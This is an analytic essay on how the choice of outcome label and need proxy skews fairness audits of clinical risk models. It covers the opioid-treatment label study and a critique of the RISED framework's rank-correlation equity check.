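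These figures don't support a simple rule about whether changing the outlines exaggerates or hides the gap. According to the paper's main text, enlarging outlines exaggerates the gap and shrinking them hides it, but in the paper's results, shrinking at 50% exaggerated it. For enlarged outlines, the main text gives a recorded gap of 8.3 and a true gap of 1.7, whereas the two gaps were equal in the smaller experiment.

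To correct the model, Parikh and colleagues then gave it each picture's group during training, so that it could learn the two drawing styles separately. Afterwards they had it outline every face in the style of the men's labels. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the recorded gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0. An auditor with only the recorded outlines would therefore have rejected the correction, even though it worked. The correction requires knowing which group has the better labels, and it recovered only about 2 of 9 points when the annotators had shrunk outlines in both groups.

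### Telling a faulty model from faulty labels

When an equity check fails, the auditor needs to know whether to repair the model or the labels. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) presents a diagnostic for deciding which, and tests it on synthetic patients with 16 diseases.

They created two kinds of disparity. To create the model-driven kind, they inflated some features for a disadvantaged group after fixing the labels, so the model relied on misleading information even though the patients' true risk hadn't changed. To create the label-driven kind, they flipped about 40% of the labels for uninsured patients, compared with about 4% in the undamaged data.

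The diagnostic uses two measurements:

- It replaces the disadvantaged group's suspect features with typical values from a reference group and records how far the predictions move. A large movement points to the model.
- It calculates how far predictions are from labels in the affected group, compared with everyone else. A large difference points to the labels.

It compares both results with a control dataset for the same disease, with no added disparity. For diabetes, the model-driven disparity raised the first measurement from 0.282 to 0.398, and the label-driven disparity raised the second from 0.104 to 0.187. Across all diseases and repetitions, the diagnostic classified all 144 cases correctly, including the controls.

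Roy and colleagues then tested the diagnostic in cases that violate its assumptions. When the model and the labels both contributed to the disparity, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in 27, because it can return only one cause. When they gave it the wrong list of suspect features, it missed the model-driven disparity in all 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, without any warning that something was wrong.

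Real audits also lack a matched control, because a hospital has no copy of its patients with the disparity removed. Random flips are an odd model of poor record-keeping. If 30% of patients have a disease and 40% of labels flip in either direction, 46% of patients will be recorded as having it, whereas poor access to doctors usually makes disease look rarer.

More importantly for label bias, the second measurement only detects labels that disagree with the model's predictions. If the labels are consistently wrong, a model can learn the error and produce predictions that match them, as the outline model did when all the women's outlines were too small. The diagnostic would probably also miss the problem with using spending as the label, because the care-management algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups.

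### Finding a biased proxy without an unbiased one

Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to expose a biased one, and they leave open whether auditors can manage without it. Recorded data alone can't be enough. Suppose the records show a disease in 30% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B may really be healthier, or both groups may have a rate of 30%, with doctors missing a third of the cases in B. If the two situations produce identical records, any calculation on those records will give the same result, so a method can tell them apart only by adding an assumption.

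One option is to assume that most labels are right. Parikh and colleagues flagged labels that contradicted a model's confident predictions. As they raised the share of women's outlines that they shrank from none to half, the estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The method also correctly detected that the outlines were too small. But it was less able to reveal the errors when all of the women's outlines were shrunk. The estimated error rate over both groups fell to 3.1%, from 7.6% when half were shrunk.

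*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* offers another measure that needs no unbiased test data. The measure rose when the researchers flipped labels, while their measures of other data problems stayed constant. This shows that it responds to label bias, but a high value in real data could still have another cause.

Having several imperfect labels can help. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate each label's error rates from the pattern of agreement between labels, provided that their errors are independent once the true outcome is fixed. The correction then reverses the algebra from earlier:

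true share = (recorded share − f) / (t − f).

If a label catches 80% of true cases and wrongly marks 10% of the rest, a recorded share of 38% means a true share of 40%. Assuming that proxies err independently is difficult to justify, because diagnoses, prescriptions and spending all depend on seeing a doctor and so tend to miss illness in the same people. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) separates the true outcome from the bias in a recorded one, but it assumes that the additional proxies are free of that bias, so the same difficulty remains.

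Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, asks a narrower question that doesn't require the true outcome. A model meant to predict success in law school should predict grades better than it predicts race. Coston calls grades a permissible outcome and race an impermissible one. The test works as follows:

1. Convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using data set aside for this purpose.
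2. Calculate a loss for each person and outcome, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what was actually true.
3. Test statistically whether the loss is larger for the impermissible outcome than for the permissible ones.

If it is, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students would get above-median grades in their first year of law school. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any of the three permissible outcomes for 91% of people.

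That figure is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were White. Guessing a 93% chance of being White for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.25, while guessing a 50% chance of above-median grades gives 0.69. A score with no information about race or grades would therefore seem to predict race better, by 0.44. In a version of the test with a single permissible outcome, the measured difference was 0.50, so most of it could come from how common the outcomes were. Converting the scores separately for each outcome doesn't remove this problem.

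The same problem may explain why a model trained to hide race also failed, even though its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than the ordinary model's did (0.39). Coston's concern about the ordinary model still seems justified, because that model's AUROC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUROC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, with re-arrest as the permissible outcome. The results were inconclusive for both race and being under 25, though the result for race narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0255, against a required 0.025). Coston warns that a model could pass the test while predicting a poor proxy, since re-arrest might be easier to predict than race and still be a bad measure of crime.

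Passing the test can mean very little, as the care-management score shows. Suppose an auditor treats being among the costliest 3% of patients as the permissible outcome and being Black as the impermissible one. About 12% of the patients were Black, so guessing the same probability for every patient gives average losses of 0.13 for high cost and 0.37 for race. With enough patients, even a useless score would pass, and the calculation would not test whether cost is a fair measure of need.

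## Opioid treatment: four outcome labels, two opposite verdicts

Clinics often have several usable labels and no obvious way to tell which is best. Park, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained the same kind of model on four labels for one set of patients. Two of the labels made the model appear to favour White patients, and the other two made it appear to favour Black patients.

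The researchers, who worked at IBM, used insurance records from 2013 to 2017 for 42,525 people with opioid use disorder (addiction to drugs such as heroin or prescription painkillers). All had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. In the year after diagnosis, 24.1% of the 32,518 White patients received medication for the disorder, compared with 8.6% of the 10,007 Black patients. After adjustment for clinical risk factors and earlier use of health services, White patients' odds of treatment were 3.18 times those of Black patients (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 3.43). The unadjusted ratio is about 3.4, so those factors explain little of the gap.

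More recent studies have found similar gaps. *Receipt of buprenorphine and naltrexone for opioid use disorder* (Khatri, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) found that access to buprenorphine, one of the main medicines, improved slightly between 2017 and 2022 but racial disparities persisted. The Spokesman-Recorder's *Study Finds Medicaid Delays Opioid Treatment for Black Patients* (2026) describes a study of nearly 1.2 million Medicaid enrollees in 44 states, in which Black patients were again less likely to get buprenorphine or methadone.

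### Which labels favour which group

Park and colleagues imagined a clinic that can't treat everyone and uses a model to find the patients at greatest risk. Being flagged as high risk is therefore an advantage. For each label, "high risk" meant being in the top tenth of patients on one measure during the year after diagnosis:

| Measure | Reason for considering it | Group flagged relatively more often |
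|---|---|---|
| Total healthcare cost | Health systems often use it to find expensive patients, although it also reflects access to care | Black patients |
| Cost of outpatient emergency-room visits | It should depend more on how ill patients are and less on access | Black patients |
| Cost of emergency psychiatric admissions | Mental health crises should be less tied to race than healthcare needs in general | White patients |
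| Number of psychiatric diagnoses | Researchers already use counts of chronic conditions to measure health | White patients |

Park and colleagues report that two of the four labels favour each group and that mental health labels favour White patients, but their table of flagged patients omits the number of each race, so the last column has to be inferred.

A rough check for total cost suggests that about 13% of Black patients in the test data had high costs, compared with 8% of White patients. When the researchers adjusted this model to reduce the racial gap, it correctly flagged 8 fewer Black patients, or 3% of the Black patients who actually had high costs. It also correctly flagged 37 more White patients, or 7% of the White patients with high costs. That implies about 270 high-cost patients among the roughly 2,000 Black patients in the test data, and 530 among the roughly 6,500 White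 patients. The total of 800 is close to the 850 expected in the top tenth.

The averages for the whole cohort fit two more rows. Black patients had higher emergency-room costs ($1,100 against $600) and fewer psychiatric diagnoses (1.1 against 1.3). Psychiatric admissions are harder to explain, because Black patients' average cost was higher ($1,300 against $1,100). But only about 5% of patients had an emergency psychiatric admission in the year before diagnosis. If the next year was similar, the "top tenth" by cost was everyone with an admission. After adjustment, White patients were slightly more likely to have one, so Black patients could have had fewer but more expensive admissions.

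The choice of label also determines who benefits from a correction. Park and colleagues used reweighing, which makes some training examples count more than others. The standard method weights each combination of group and label by the share of the data it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Based on the estimates above, high-cost Black patients would get a weight of about 0.7 and high-cost White patients about 1.15. The correction therefore moves places towards White patients, who were already nearly three times as likely to receive treatment. With a psychiatric label, the same method would move places towards Black patients.

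### When two checks disagree

The study measured the true-positive gap as well as the selection-rate gap. A model's true-positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, and the gap is the difference in that rate between groups. In a poster on the same study, Park and colleagues argue that finding true positives matters more than avoiding false positives if the treatment is beneficial, but not if it could harm people who don't need it.

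For total cost, both checks pointed towards Black patients. The true-positive gap was 14 percentage points, and reweighing cut it to 5. For emergency-room cost, the selection-rate gap suggested bias, but the true-positive gap gave too little evidence to conclude there was any.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40 of 200 patients in group B and 20 of 200 in group A go on to have high emergency-room costs. In each group, a model flags half of these patients and 10 others. It flags 30 patients from B and 20 from A, a selection-rate gap of 5 percentage points, but its true-positive rate is 50% in both groups. The selection rates differ because high costs are twice as common in B. Neither check shows whether B really has more emergencies or whether the label is biased.

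### Sicker on average, but not at the same score

Black patients flagged by the total-cost model had an average comorbidity index of 3.4, compared with 2.6 for flagged White patients. This index summarises the other illnesses a patient had before the opioid diagnosis. Park and colleagues liken the difference to the result of the 2019 care-management audit. That comparison would suggest the model disadvantages Black patients, even though it flags a larger share of them.

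However, the 2019 audit compared patients with equal scores, whereas flagged patients can have any score above the threshold. Suppose everyone with a score of 90 has 2 illnesses and everyone with a score of 99 has 6, whatever their group. If 80% of the flagged patients in group A score 90 and the rest score 99, they average 2.8 illnesses. If 40% of those in group B score 90 and the rest score 99, they average 4.4. Flagged patients in group B are then sicker on average, even though equally ill patients get the same score in both groups.

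Something similar probably happened here. The flagged Black patients cost 56% more than the flagged White patients ($77,200 against $49,400), whereas Black and White patients with equal scores in the 2019 audit had nearly equal costs. Unless the model badly underestimated Black patients' costs, many of the flagged Black patients must have been well above the threshold.

The opioid cohort also differs from the 2019 data, in which less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Its spending per point of comorbidity was about the same for Black patients ($24,300) and White patients ($24,800). By this measure, I see no sign that spending understated Black patients' illness, though the comorbidity index includes only illnesses that doctors recorded.

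### The label closest to the problem

Park and colleagues propose choosing the label most directly related to the problem, which they take to be substance abuse and mental health care. This rule supports using the psychiatric labels, and they conclude that models trained on such labels would unfairly favour White patients.

The rule makes sense because total cost covers every kind of illness. Black patients in the cohort were older than White patients (41.7 years on average against 37.1) and had more coexisting conditions. Patients flagged for total cost were in their late forties on average, while those flagged for psychiatric admissions were in their thirties. A clinic that relied on total cost might therefore give places to people with expensive physical illnesses that addiction treatment would do little to help.

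But a label can be closely related to the problem and still be biased. Psychiatric diagnoses depend on access to a doctor, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a White person may be more likely to get a diagnosis for the same disease. Admissions also depend on a clinician's judgement and on whether a hospital has a bed.

The patients flagged for having many psychiatric diagnoses give some reason for concern:

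| Average among flagged patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnoses | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Comorbidity index | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Cost of outpatient emergency-room visits | $2,800 | $1,200 |
| Cost of emergency psychiatric admissions | $9,600 | $6,200 |
| Share who received medication treatment | 3.5% | 15.5% |

The two groups had the same number of diagnoses, but Black patients had 55% higher costs for psychiatric emergencies. We would expect this if doctors missed more psychiatric illness in Black patients. The difference doesn't prove that they did, because these figures are again averages over patients with different scores, and Black patients might have gone to more expensive hospitals. If doctors did miss more illness in Black patients, Park and colleagues would be right that the model is unfair to them, but the clinic would also have a reason not to train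 on this label.

It's also debatable which label is closest to opioid addiction. Overdose seems closer than a count of psychiatric diagnoses, and the researchers had data on it, but they didn't train a model to predict it. Among flagged patients, White patients had a higher overdose rate than Black patients under all four labels (4.5% against 2.5% under total cost, for example). These rates exclude anyone who died of an overdose within a year of diagnosis, because the study included only patients who stayed enrolled for that full year.

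The clinic's real aim is to find people whom treatment would help. In this cohort, treated patients had fewer emergency-room visits and lower costs, but no lower risk of overdose. The Spokesman-Recorder article, however, cites strong evidence from elsewhere that the medicines reduce overdoses. Based on this cohort's results, emergency-room cost is at least as good an outcome label as the psychiatric ones, and it leads to the opposite verdict.

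### Outcomes that depend on treatment

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be the wrong target. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) points out that doctors usually want to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care, but recorded outcomes reflect the care each patient got.

Tal's main example is a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A second model, trained on the same data, associated asthma with a lower risk of death, probably because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The death records were accurate, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have turned away people who needed urgent care.

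The opioid labels have the same weakness. If medication keeps patients out of the emergency room, it also keeps them out of the top tenth for emergency-room costs, so a model trained on that label rates similar patients as low-risk. White patients received medication far more often, so more of their underlying risk would be hidden. Without treatment, their costs would presumably have been higher, and the two cost labels would have favoured Black patients by less.

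The treatment rates fit this explanation. Between 11.8% and 16.3% of flagged White patients received medication, depending on the label, compared with 24.1% of all White patients. Doctors may also have been less willing to prescribe it to patients with complicated illnesses, which would produce the same pattern.

Tal concludes that choosing better labels can't fully solve this problem. Developers have to state which conditions they want to hold equal, then use medical knowledge and causal methods to estimate what would have happened under those conditions. For opioid treatment, that would mean predicting each patient's risk without medication.

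### Combining several labels

A developer who can't settle on one label can use a weighted mixture. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term multi-target multiplicity for the variation in decisions that results from having several reasonable labels. Their method trains one model per label, puts the predictions on a common scale and averages them:

score = w₁ × prediction₁ + w₂ × prediction₂ + … + wₖ × predictionₖ,

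where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Using a single label means giving it a weight of 1. The method then measures ambiguity, which is the share of people who would be selected under some weights but not others.

Suppose three patients compete for one place. On the common scale, the first has a predicted cost of 2 and predicted illness of 0, the second has 0.5 and 1.5, and the third has 0.8 for both. If cost has weight w and illness has weight 1 − w, their scores are 2w, 1.5 − w and 0.8. The first patient gets the place when w is above 0.5, and the second gets it when w is below 0.5. The third never does, because one of the others always scores at least 1. Two of the three decisions depend on the weights, so the ambiguity is 67%.

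Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried this on the synthetic care-management data. They used total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as labels, and selected the top 3% of patients under each. As in the 2019 study, the percentage of selected patients who were Black varied by more than 10 points between labels, while the selected patients' shares of all costs and illnesses varied by less than 5 points.

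Ambiguity was nearly 5% across the three labels. Among models that predict the same label with nearly equal accuracy, it was slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. These percentages may not be strictly comparable, because the formula the paper cites for a single label counts only selected patients, while the formula for several labels counts everyone.

The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 5% on total cost, zero on avoidable cost and 95% on chronic conditions, which is almost the same as using illness alone.

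Mixing labels had a larger effect in an artificial dataset where the protected group was mostly middle-aged. One model gave priority to younger patients and the other to older ones, but averaging the two could give priority to middle-aged patients and raise the group's selection rate for reasons unrelated to illness.

### Choosing a label for its verdict

The same optimisation can find the weights that select the fewest people from a group. A developer could present either extreme as a reasonable compromise between accepted labels.

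A company could use the labels in the opioid study in a similar way, without any optimisation. If accused of favouring White patients, it could switch to total cost and report a gap in the other direction. To report no clear bias, it could train on emergency-room cost and publish only the true-positive gap. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare such selective reporting to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want.

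A model's fairness result can vary widely even when the outcome label and the type of check are fixed. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who had public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways. They varied how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups and which part of the population they tested. Their unfairness measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. For 94.5% of the models, this measure varied by at least 0.9 across the evaluations.

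That result probably exaggerates the problem for audits of two large groups. Some of the evaluations used the largest gap between any two of nine racial categories, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the data. A category with so few people can easily produce a gap close to 1.

Simson and colleagues recommend reporting the results of every reasonable evaluation, so that readers can see whether a favourable one is typical. Committing to a label and a check before seeing any results would also make it harder to choose them for the verdict they produce. Neither measure prevents a developer from excluding an inconvenient label at the start.

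A clinic with several defensible labels still has to decide whom to treat. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest looking for people whose selection doesn't depend on how the labels are weighted. When they selected the top 10% of patients in the care-management data, more than half of the places went to the same people under every weighting, so the clinic could give those people priority with some confidence. The overlap would probably be smaller with the opioid labels, since the groups flagged using total cost and psychiatric admissions differed in average age by about a decade.

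## RISED: a test suite that reports proxy-dependence instead of pass or fail

When reasonable labels disagree, an auditor can report the disagreement itself instead of picking a winner. Bellibatlu and colleagues built this option into their RISED framework for clinical software. The name stands for the five things its tests cover:

- Reliability: whether predictions stay the same when a hospital records the same facts in a slightly different form.
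- Inclusivity: whether the model is about equally accurate for each demographic group.
- Sensitivity: how many patients change category when the hospital moves the threshold.
- Equity: whether scores follow an independent measure of need.
- Deployability: whether the model is fast enough and its explanations are consistent.

Four of RISED's five parts result in pass, fail or inconclusive, depending mainly on whether a 95% confidence interval lies on one side of a cutoff. Equity always gets the label "diagnostic" instead.

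### The two equity measurements

The need-prediction correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and a need proxy, calculated over all patients. The default cutoff is 0.70. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this correlation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and they say their cutoffs come from convention and judgement. They have no evidence yet linking the cutoffs to patient outcomes.

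The group gap is a group's average score minus its average need, and the limit is 0.10 in either direction. If a group's scores average 0.25 and its need averages 0.40, the gap is −0.15, so the model underestimates that group's need by more than the limit allows. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of error. Scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so an auditor who measures need by counting illnesses first has to rescale the count to the same range.

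Both measurements are only as good as the need proxy. The paper's warnings amount to three conditions:

- The proxy lies outside the model's inputs.
- The proxy is independent of the outcome label. (The software prints a warning if the user supplies the outcome label itself.)
- The proxy doesn't share underlying causes with the outcome, in the way that recorded illness and spending both depend on access to doctors.

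These conditions are too strict if we take them literally. The model calculates its score from its inputs, so a proxy statistically independent of those inputs would be uncorrelated with the score. Illness also contributes to nearly every health outcome, and a need proxy unrelated to illness would be useless. A workable version is that the proxy is recorded separately and doesn't copy the model's inputs or share their errors. The paper's suggested proxies fit this version: acuity scores from nurses, hospital admissions within a fixed period after the model scores a patient, and deaths after discharge.

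### Why a flip doesn't block deployment

If a model passes with one proxy for need and fails with another, the correlation isn't measuring a single concept of need. A failure might reflect a bad model or a bad proxy, and a pass is just as ambiguous. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat such a flip as "a procurement requirement, not a deployment block", which means the hospital has to obtain a better measure of need and run both calculations again.

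Bellibatlu and colleagues want the hospital to look for a better measure before it starts using the model, and they call the evidence incomplete until it does. But the software leaves equity out when it decides whether a model passes overall, so a hospital could pass the other four tests and never look for that measure. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make anyone treat the results as binding.

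### What happened in the cohorts

The version that Bellibatlu and colleagues released on 30 May 2026 covers seven cohorts. One is synthetic, with 10,000 patients. Its outcome label is an adverse clinical event. The researchers assigned this label to the 30% of patients who scored highest on a formula that combined age, illnesses, earlier hospital use and neighbourhood deprivation with random noise. The other need proxy is the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious illnesses.

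The largest real cohort, Diabetes 130, contains 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes at 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. The model predicts whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A more recent cohort contains 9,747 adults from the 2024 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), and its model predicts whether each person had ever been told they had coronary heart disease or a heart attack.

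| Cohort | Correlation with the outcome label (95% interval) | Other need proxy | Correlation with that proxy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.732 (0.713 to 0.749) | Charlson index | 0.599 (0.572 to 0.627) |
| Diabetes 130 | 0.149 (0.136 to 0.164) | Number of earlier inpatient stays | 0.762 (0.756 to 0.768) |
| NHIS 2024 | 0.307 (0.271 to 0.340) | General health | 0.505 (0.470 to 0.538) |

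With a cutoff of 0.70, the synthetic model passes on the outcome label and fails on the Charlson index. The Diabetes 130 model does the opposite. The NHIS model fails on both, so its verdict doesn't depend on the proxy, although its correlation does. In a small cohort of heart patients, the correlation with cholesterol was negative. The paper reports proxy-dependence in all seven cohorts.

The intervals for Diabetes 130 are probably too narrow because some patients appear more than once, and the calculation treats every stay as a separate person.

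### When the proxy is also a model input

The 0.762 in Diabetes 130 is close to meaningless, though it looks like the best result in the table. The number of earlier inpatient stays is one of the model's inputs. People with many earlier stays tend to return, so the model gives them higher scores, and the scores therefore correlate with the number of stays.

Suppose a hospital replaced the model's score with the number of earlier stays. The new score's correlation with the need proxy would be exactly 1, so it would pass even if half the sickest patients had never been able to get a hospital bed. An auditor who finds a high correlation with an input learns that the model relies on that input, which anyone with access to the model could have checked directly.

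Using the outcome label as the need proxy is circular in a different way. The model was trained to predict that label, so the correlation measures how well the training worked. For example, this happens when an auditor tests the care-management score against spending.

The synthetic cohort is circular in two ways. The Charlson index is a model input, and the software calculates it from illnesses that are also inputs. The formula for the outcome label also uses the index. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out both problems and call the index only "less circular" than the label.

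The score's correlation with the Charlson index was just 0.599, even though the index was an input, because age and earlier hospital stays both mattered more to the model's predictions. People aged 75 or over made up 28% of the cohort but 59% of those with the adverse event. A model that has learned this will rank a fairly healthy 80-year-old above a sicker 50-year-old, which lowers the correlation with illness. Whether this ranking is unfair depends on what the score is for.

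Removing the proxy from the inputs would help, but not enough if close substitutes remained. In Diabetes 130, a model without the number of earlier stays could still get much of the same information from any other record of past hospital use.

### How the correlation depends on prevalence

The low figures in the table have a separate, purely arithmetic explanation. An outcome label such as readmission has only two values, and a rank correlation with a two-valued variable usually can't reach 1.

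SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics program, describes the calculation. The program ranks both variables, gives tied values the average of their ranks, and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Suppose one of ten patients has the outcome, and a perfect model gives that patient the highest score. The scores have ranks 1 to 10. On the label, the nine patients without the outcome are tied, so each gets the average rank of 5, and the patient with the outcome gets 10. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is only 0.52, even though the model has made no mistakes. It is lowered because the model spreads nine patients over ranks 1 to 9, while the label puts them all at 5.

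For the general case, let n be the number of patients, p the prevalence (the share who have the outcome) and A the AUROC, and assume no two patients have the same score.

1. The label's ranks take only two values. Pearson's correlation stays the same if we replace them with 0 and 1.
2. The correlation between a set of ranks and a 0/1 variable is (M₁ − M₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / s. Here M₁ and M₀ are the average score ranks of patients with and without the outcome, and s is the standard deviation of the ranks.
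3. A patient's rank is one more than the number of patients with lower scores. By the definition of AUROC, a patient with the outcome outranks a share A of those without it, on average. Counting the patients below each person in both groups gives M₁ − M₀ = n(2A − 1)/2. This is n/2 for a perfect model and zero for a useless one.
4. The standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to n is almost exactly n/√12.

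Putting these together, n cancels out:

rank correlation = (2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)).

The published results fit the formula:

| Cohort | Prevalence | AUROC | Correlation by the formula | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30% | 0.961 | 0.922 × 0.794 = 0.732 | 0.732 |
| NHIS 2024 | 7.5% | 0.836 | 0.672 × 0.456 = 0.307 | 0.307 |

For Diabetes 130, working backwards through the formula from an AUROC of 0.636 and a correlation of 0.149 implies that about 11% of stays led to a readmission. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, supports this estimate. Predicting 11% for every stay would score about 0.100, and the model scored slightly better, at 0.096.

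Bellibatlu and colleagues also trained two other kinds of model on the synthetic cohort. All three models had similar correlations with the outcome label (0.722 to 0.734), which the researchers take as confirmation that proxy-dependence comes from the data. A simpler explanation is that, by the formula, the correlation depends only on AUROC and prevalence when the need proxy is the outcome label. The three models had nearly equal AUROCs (0.955 to 0.963) and the same prevalence, so their correlations had to be nearly equal too.

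### No model can pass below 20.6%

A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, so the highest possible correlation is √(3p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to 0.70 gives a prevalence of 20.6%. If fewer patients than that have the outcome, every model fails. (The same is true above 79.4%.)

| Prevalence | Highest possible correlation | AUROC needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 | Impossible |
| 10% | 0.52 | Impossible |
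| 20% | 0.69 | Impossible |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.967 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.941 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.904 |

Even at the most favourable prevalence, a model needs an AUROC above 0.90, and few models that predict hospital outcomes do that well.

*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) calls this known limitation an attainability problem. When a variable isn't continuous, a symmetric measure such as Spearman's correlation may fall short of its maximum even if the ordering is perfect.

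The correlation also has a maximum below 1 when the proxy is a count with many ties. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of patients with each value of the proxy, similar algebra gives a maximum of √(1 − q₁³ − q₂³ − …). If 80% of patients have had no earlier hospital stays, the maximum is just under 0.70, however the other 20% are distributed. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) derives limits for pairs of counts that both contain many zeros.

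The ceiling affects the cohorts differently. In Diabetes 130 it is about 0.55, so any model would have failed on the outcome label. That explains one of the two verdicts in the flip, and circularity explains much of the other. But the ceiling explains little of the gap between the two correlations. Dividing 0.149 by 0.55 gives only 0.27, because the model is weak.

In the synthetic cohort, the ceiling of 0.79 lowered the correlation that passed, so it can't have caused the disagreement with the Charlson index. The flip in the verdict still depended on an arbitrary choice. If the researchers had assigned the adverse event to the top 25% of patients instead of the top 30%, a model with the same AUROC would have had a correlation of 0.69 and failed on the outcome label as well as on the Charlson index.

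The ceiling also applies to some of the better proxies recommended to hospitals in the paper. Admission to hospital within a fixed period and death after discharge are both yes-or-no outcomes, and usually uncommon. If 10% of patients are admitted within the period, the correlation can be at most 0.52, so a hospital that followed the advice would find that its model failed.

### Where the groups are missing

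The correlation formula above has no term for group membership. A low correlation is not evidence of inequity, because a model can perform equally poorly for everyone.

The group gap does use groups, but it subtracts quantities on different scales. With the Charlson index as the need proxy, the synthetic cohort produced these gaps:

| Group | Group gap | Group gap minus 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Other | +0.22 | +0.06 |
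| White | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Hispanic | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Black | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Asian | +0.12 | −0.04 |

All five gaps are positive and exceed the limit of 0.10. Taken at face value, they imply that the model overestimates every group's need. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences between groups in how the synthetic data distribute illness. Such differences can explain why one group's gap is larger than another's, but they can't make all five gaps positive.

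The different scales of the model's scores and the Charlson index can explain the five gaps. The model predicts an event that happens to 30% of patients, so its scores average about 0.30. The Charlson index runs from 0 to 7 and averages 0.99. Dividing it by 7 to fit the range from 0 to 1 gives an average need of 0.14. The difference is 0.16, which is also the average of the five gaps weighted by group size.

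This average gap of 0.16 has no meaning because it compares the probability of an event with a fraction of the largest illness count in the data. Dividing the index by 4 instead of 7 would have reduced it to 0.05. Subtracting the shared 0.16, as in the last column, leaves every group within the limit. The largest remaining gap is for the "Other" group, which had only about 82 patients in the test data.

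When the outcome label was the need proxy, the scales matched and every gap was within the limit, as expected of a model that has learned that label.

A model can even pass both equity measurements and still treat one group badly. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half the patients in each have a need of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The model scores everyone in A correctly, but in B it gives the healthier patients 0.4 and the sicker ones 0.6. Average score equals average need in both groups, so both gaps are zero. The rank correlation is 0.89, because every sicker patient still scores above every healthier one. Yet if a programme has places for only a quarter of the patients, the sicker patients in A get all the places and equally sick patients in B get none.

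### What a repaired check would compare

A better version would assess separately how well the scores rank patients by need and whether they treat groups alike.

For ranking, the measure should reach 1 whenever the order is perfect. Cureton (1956), in *Rank-Biserial Correlation*, derived such a measure for comparing a ranking with a two-valued variable. Its limits are always −1 and +1, and when no scores are tied, it equals 2A − 1, the formula above without the ceiling. For counts and rating scales, an auditor can take all pairs of patients whose recorded need differs and calculate how often the needier patient has the higher score. With a yes-or-no proxy, this share is the AUROC, so the auditor can compare different proxies on the same scale.

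Adjusting for the ceiling can change which proxy a model seems to follow more closely. In the NHIS cohort, the model probably ranks people better by heart disease, the outcome it was meant to predict, than by general health, even though the reported correlations were 0.307 with heart disease and 0.505 with general health. The heart disease correlation had a ceiling of 0.456, and 0.307 is 67% of that. For general health to match that percentage, its ceiling would have to be about 0.75, which would require roughly three quarters of people to have given the same answer. This is unlikely because the survey normally offers five answers, from excellent to poor.

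Running the original correlation separately in each group would not fix the problem. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.85 in two groups, but 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the outcome. The correlations are 0.56 and 0.36, so the model looks much worse for the second group even though it ranks people equally well within each group.

The test of equal outcomes at equal scores is already enough to check fairness between groups. It measures need in its own units, such as illnesses or deaths per hundred patients, so nothing has to fit between 0 and 1 and a doctor can interpret the result. In the invented example, everyone with a score of 0.6 has a need of 0.8, so a plot of need against score would show the problem at once, even though these people are all in B and no one in A has the same score for comparison.

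This test needs more data than averaging over a whole group does. The top 5% of the "Other" group in the synthetic test data would be about four people, too few to estimate average need reliably. RISED already reports accuracy for groups of fewer than 30 patients without judging it, and a repaired equity check could apply the same rule to each range of scores.

### Triage acuity as the better measure

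Bellibatlu and colleagues say their most important next step is a test on MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They plan to use its triage acuity scores, the urgency levels that nurses assign on arrival, as a need proxy that is independent of the outcome. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published a later version of the framework or any cohort results with triage acuity.

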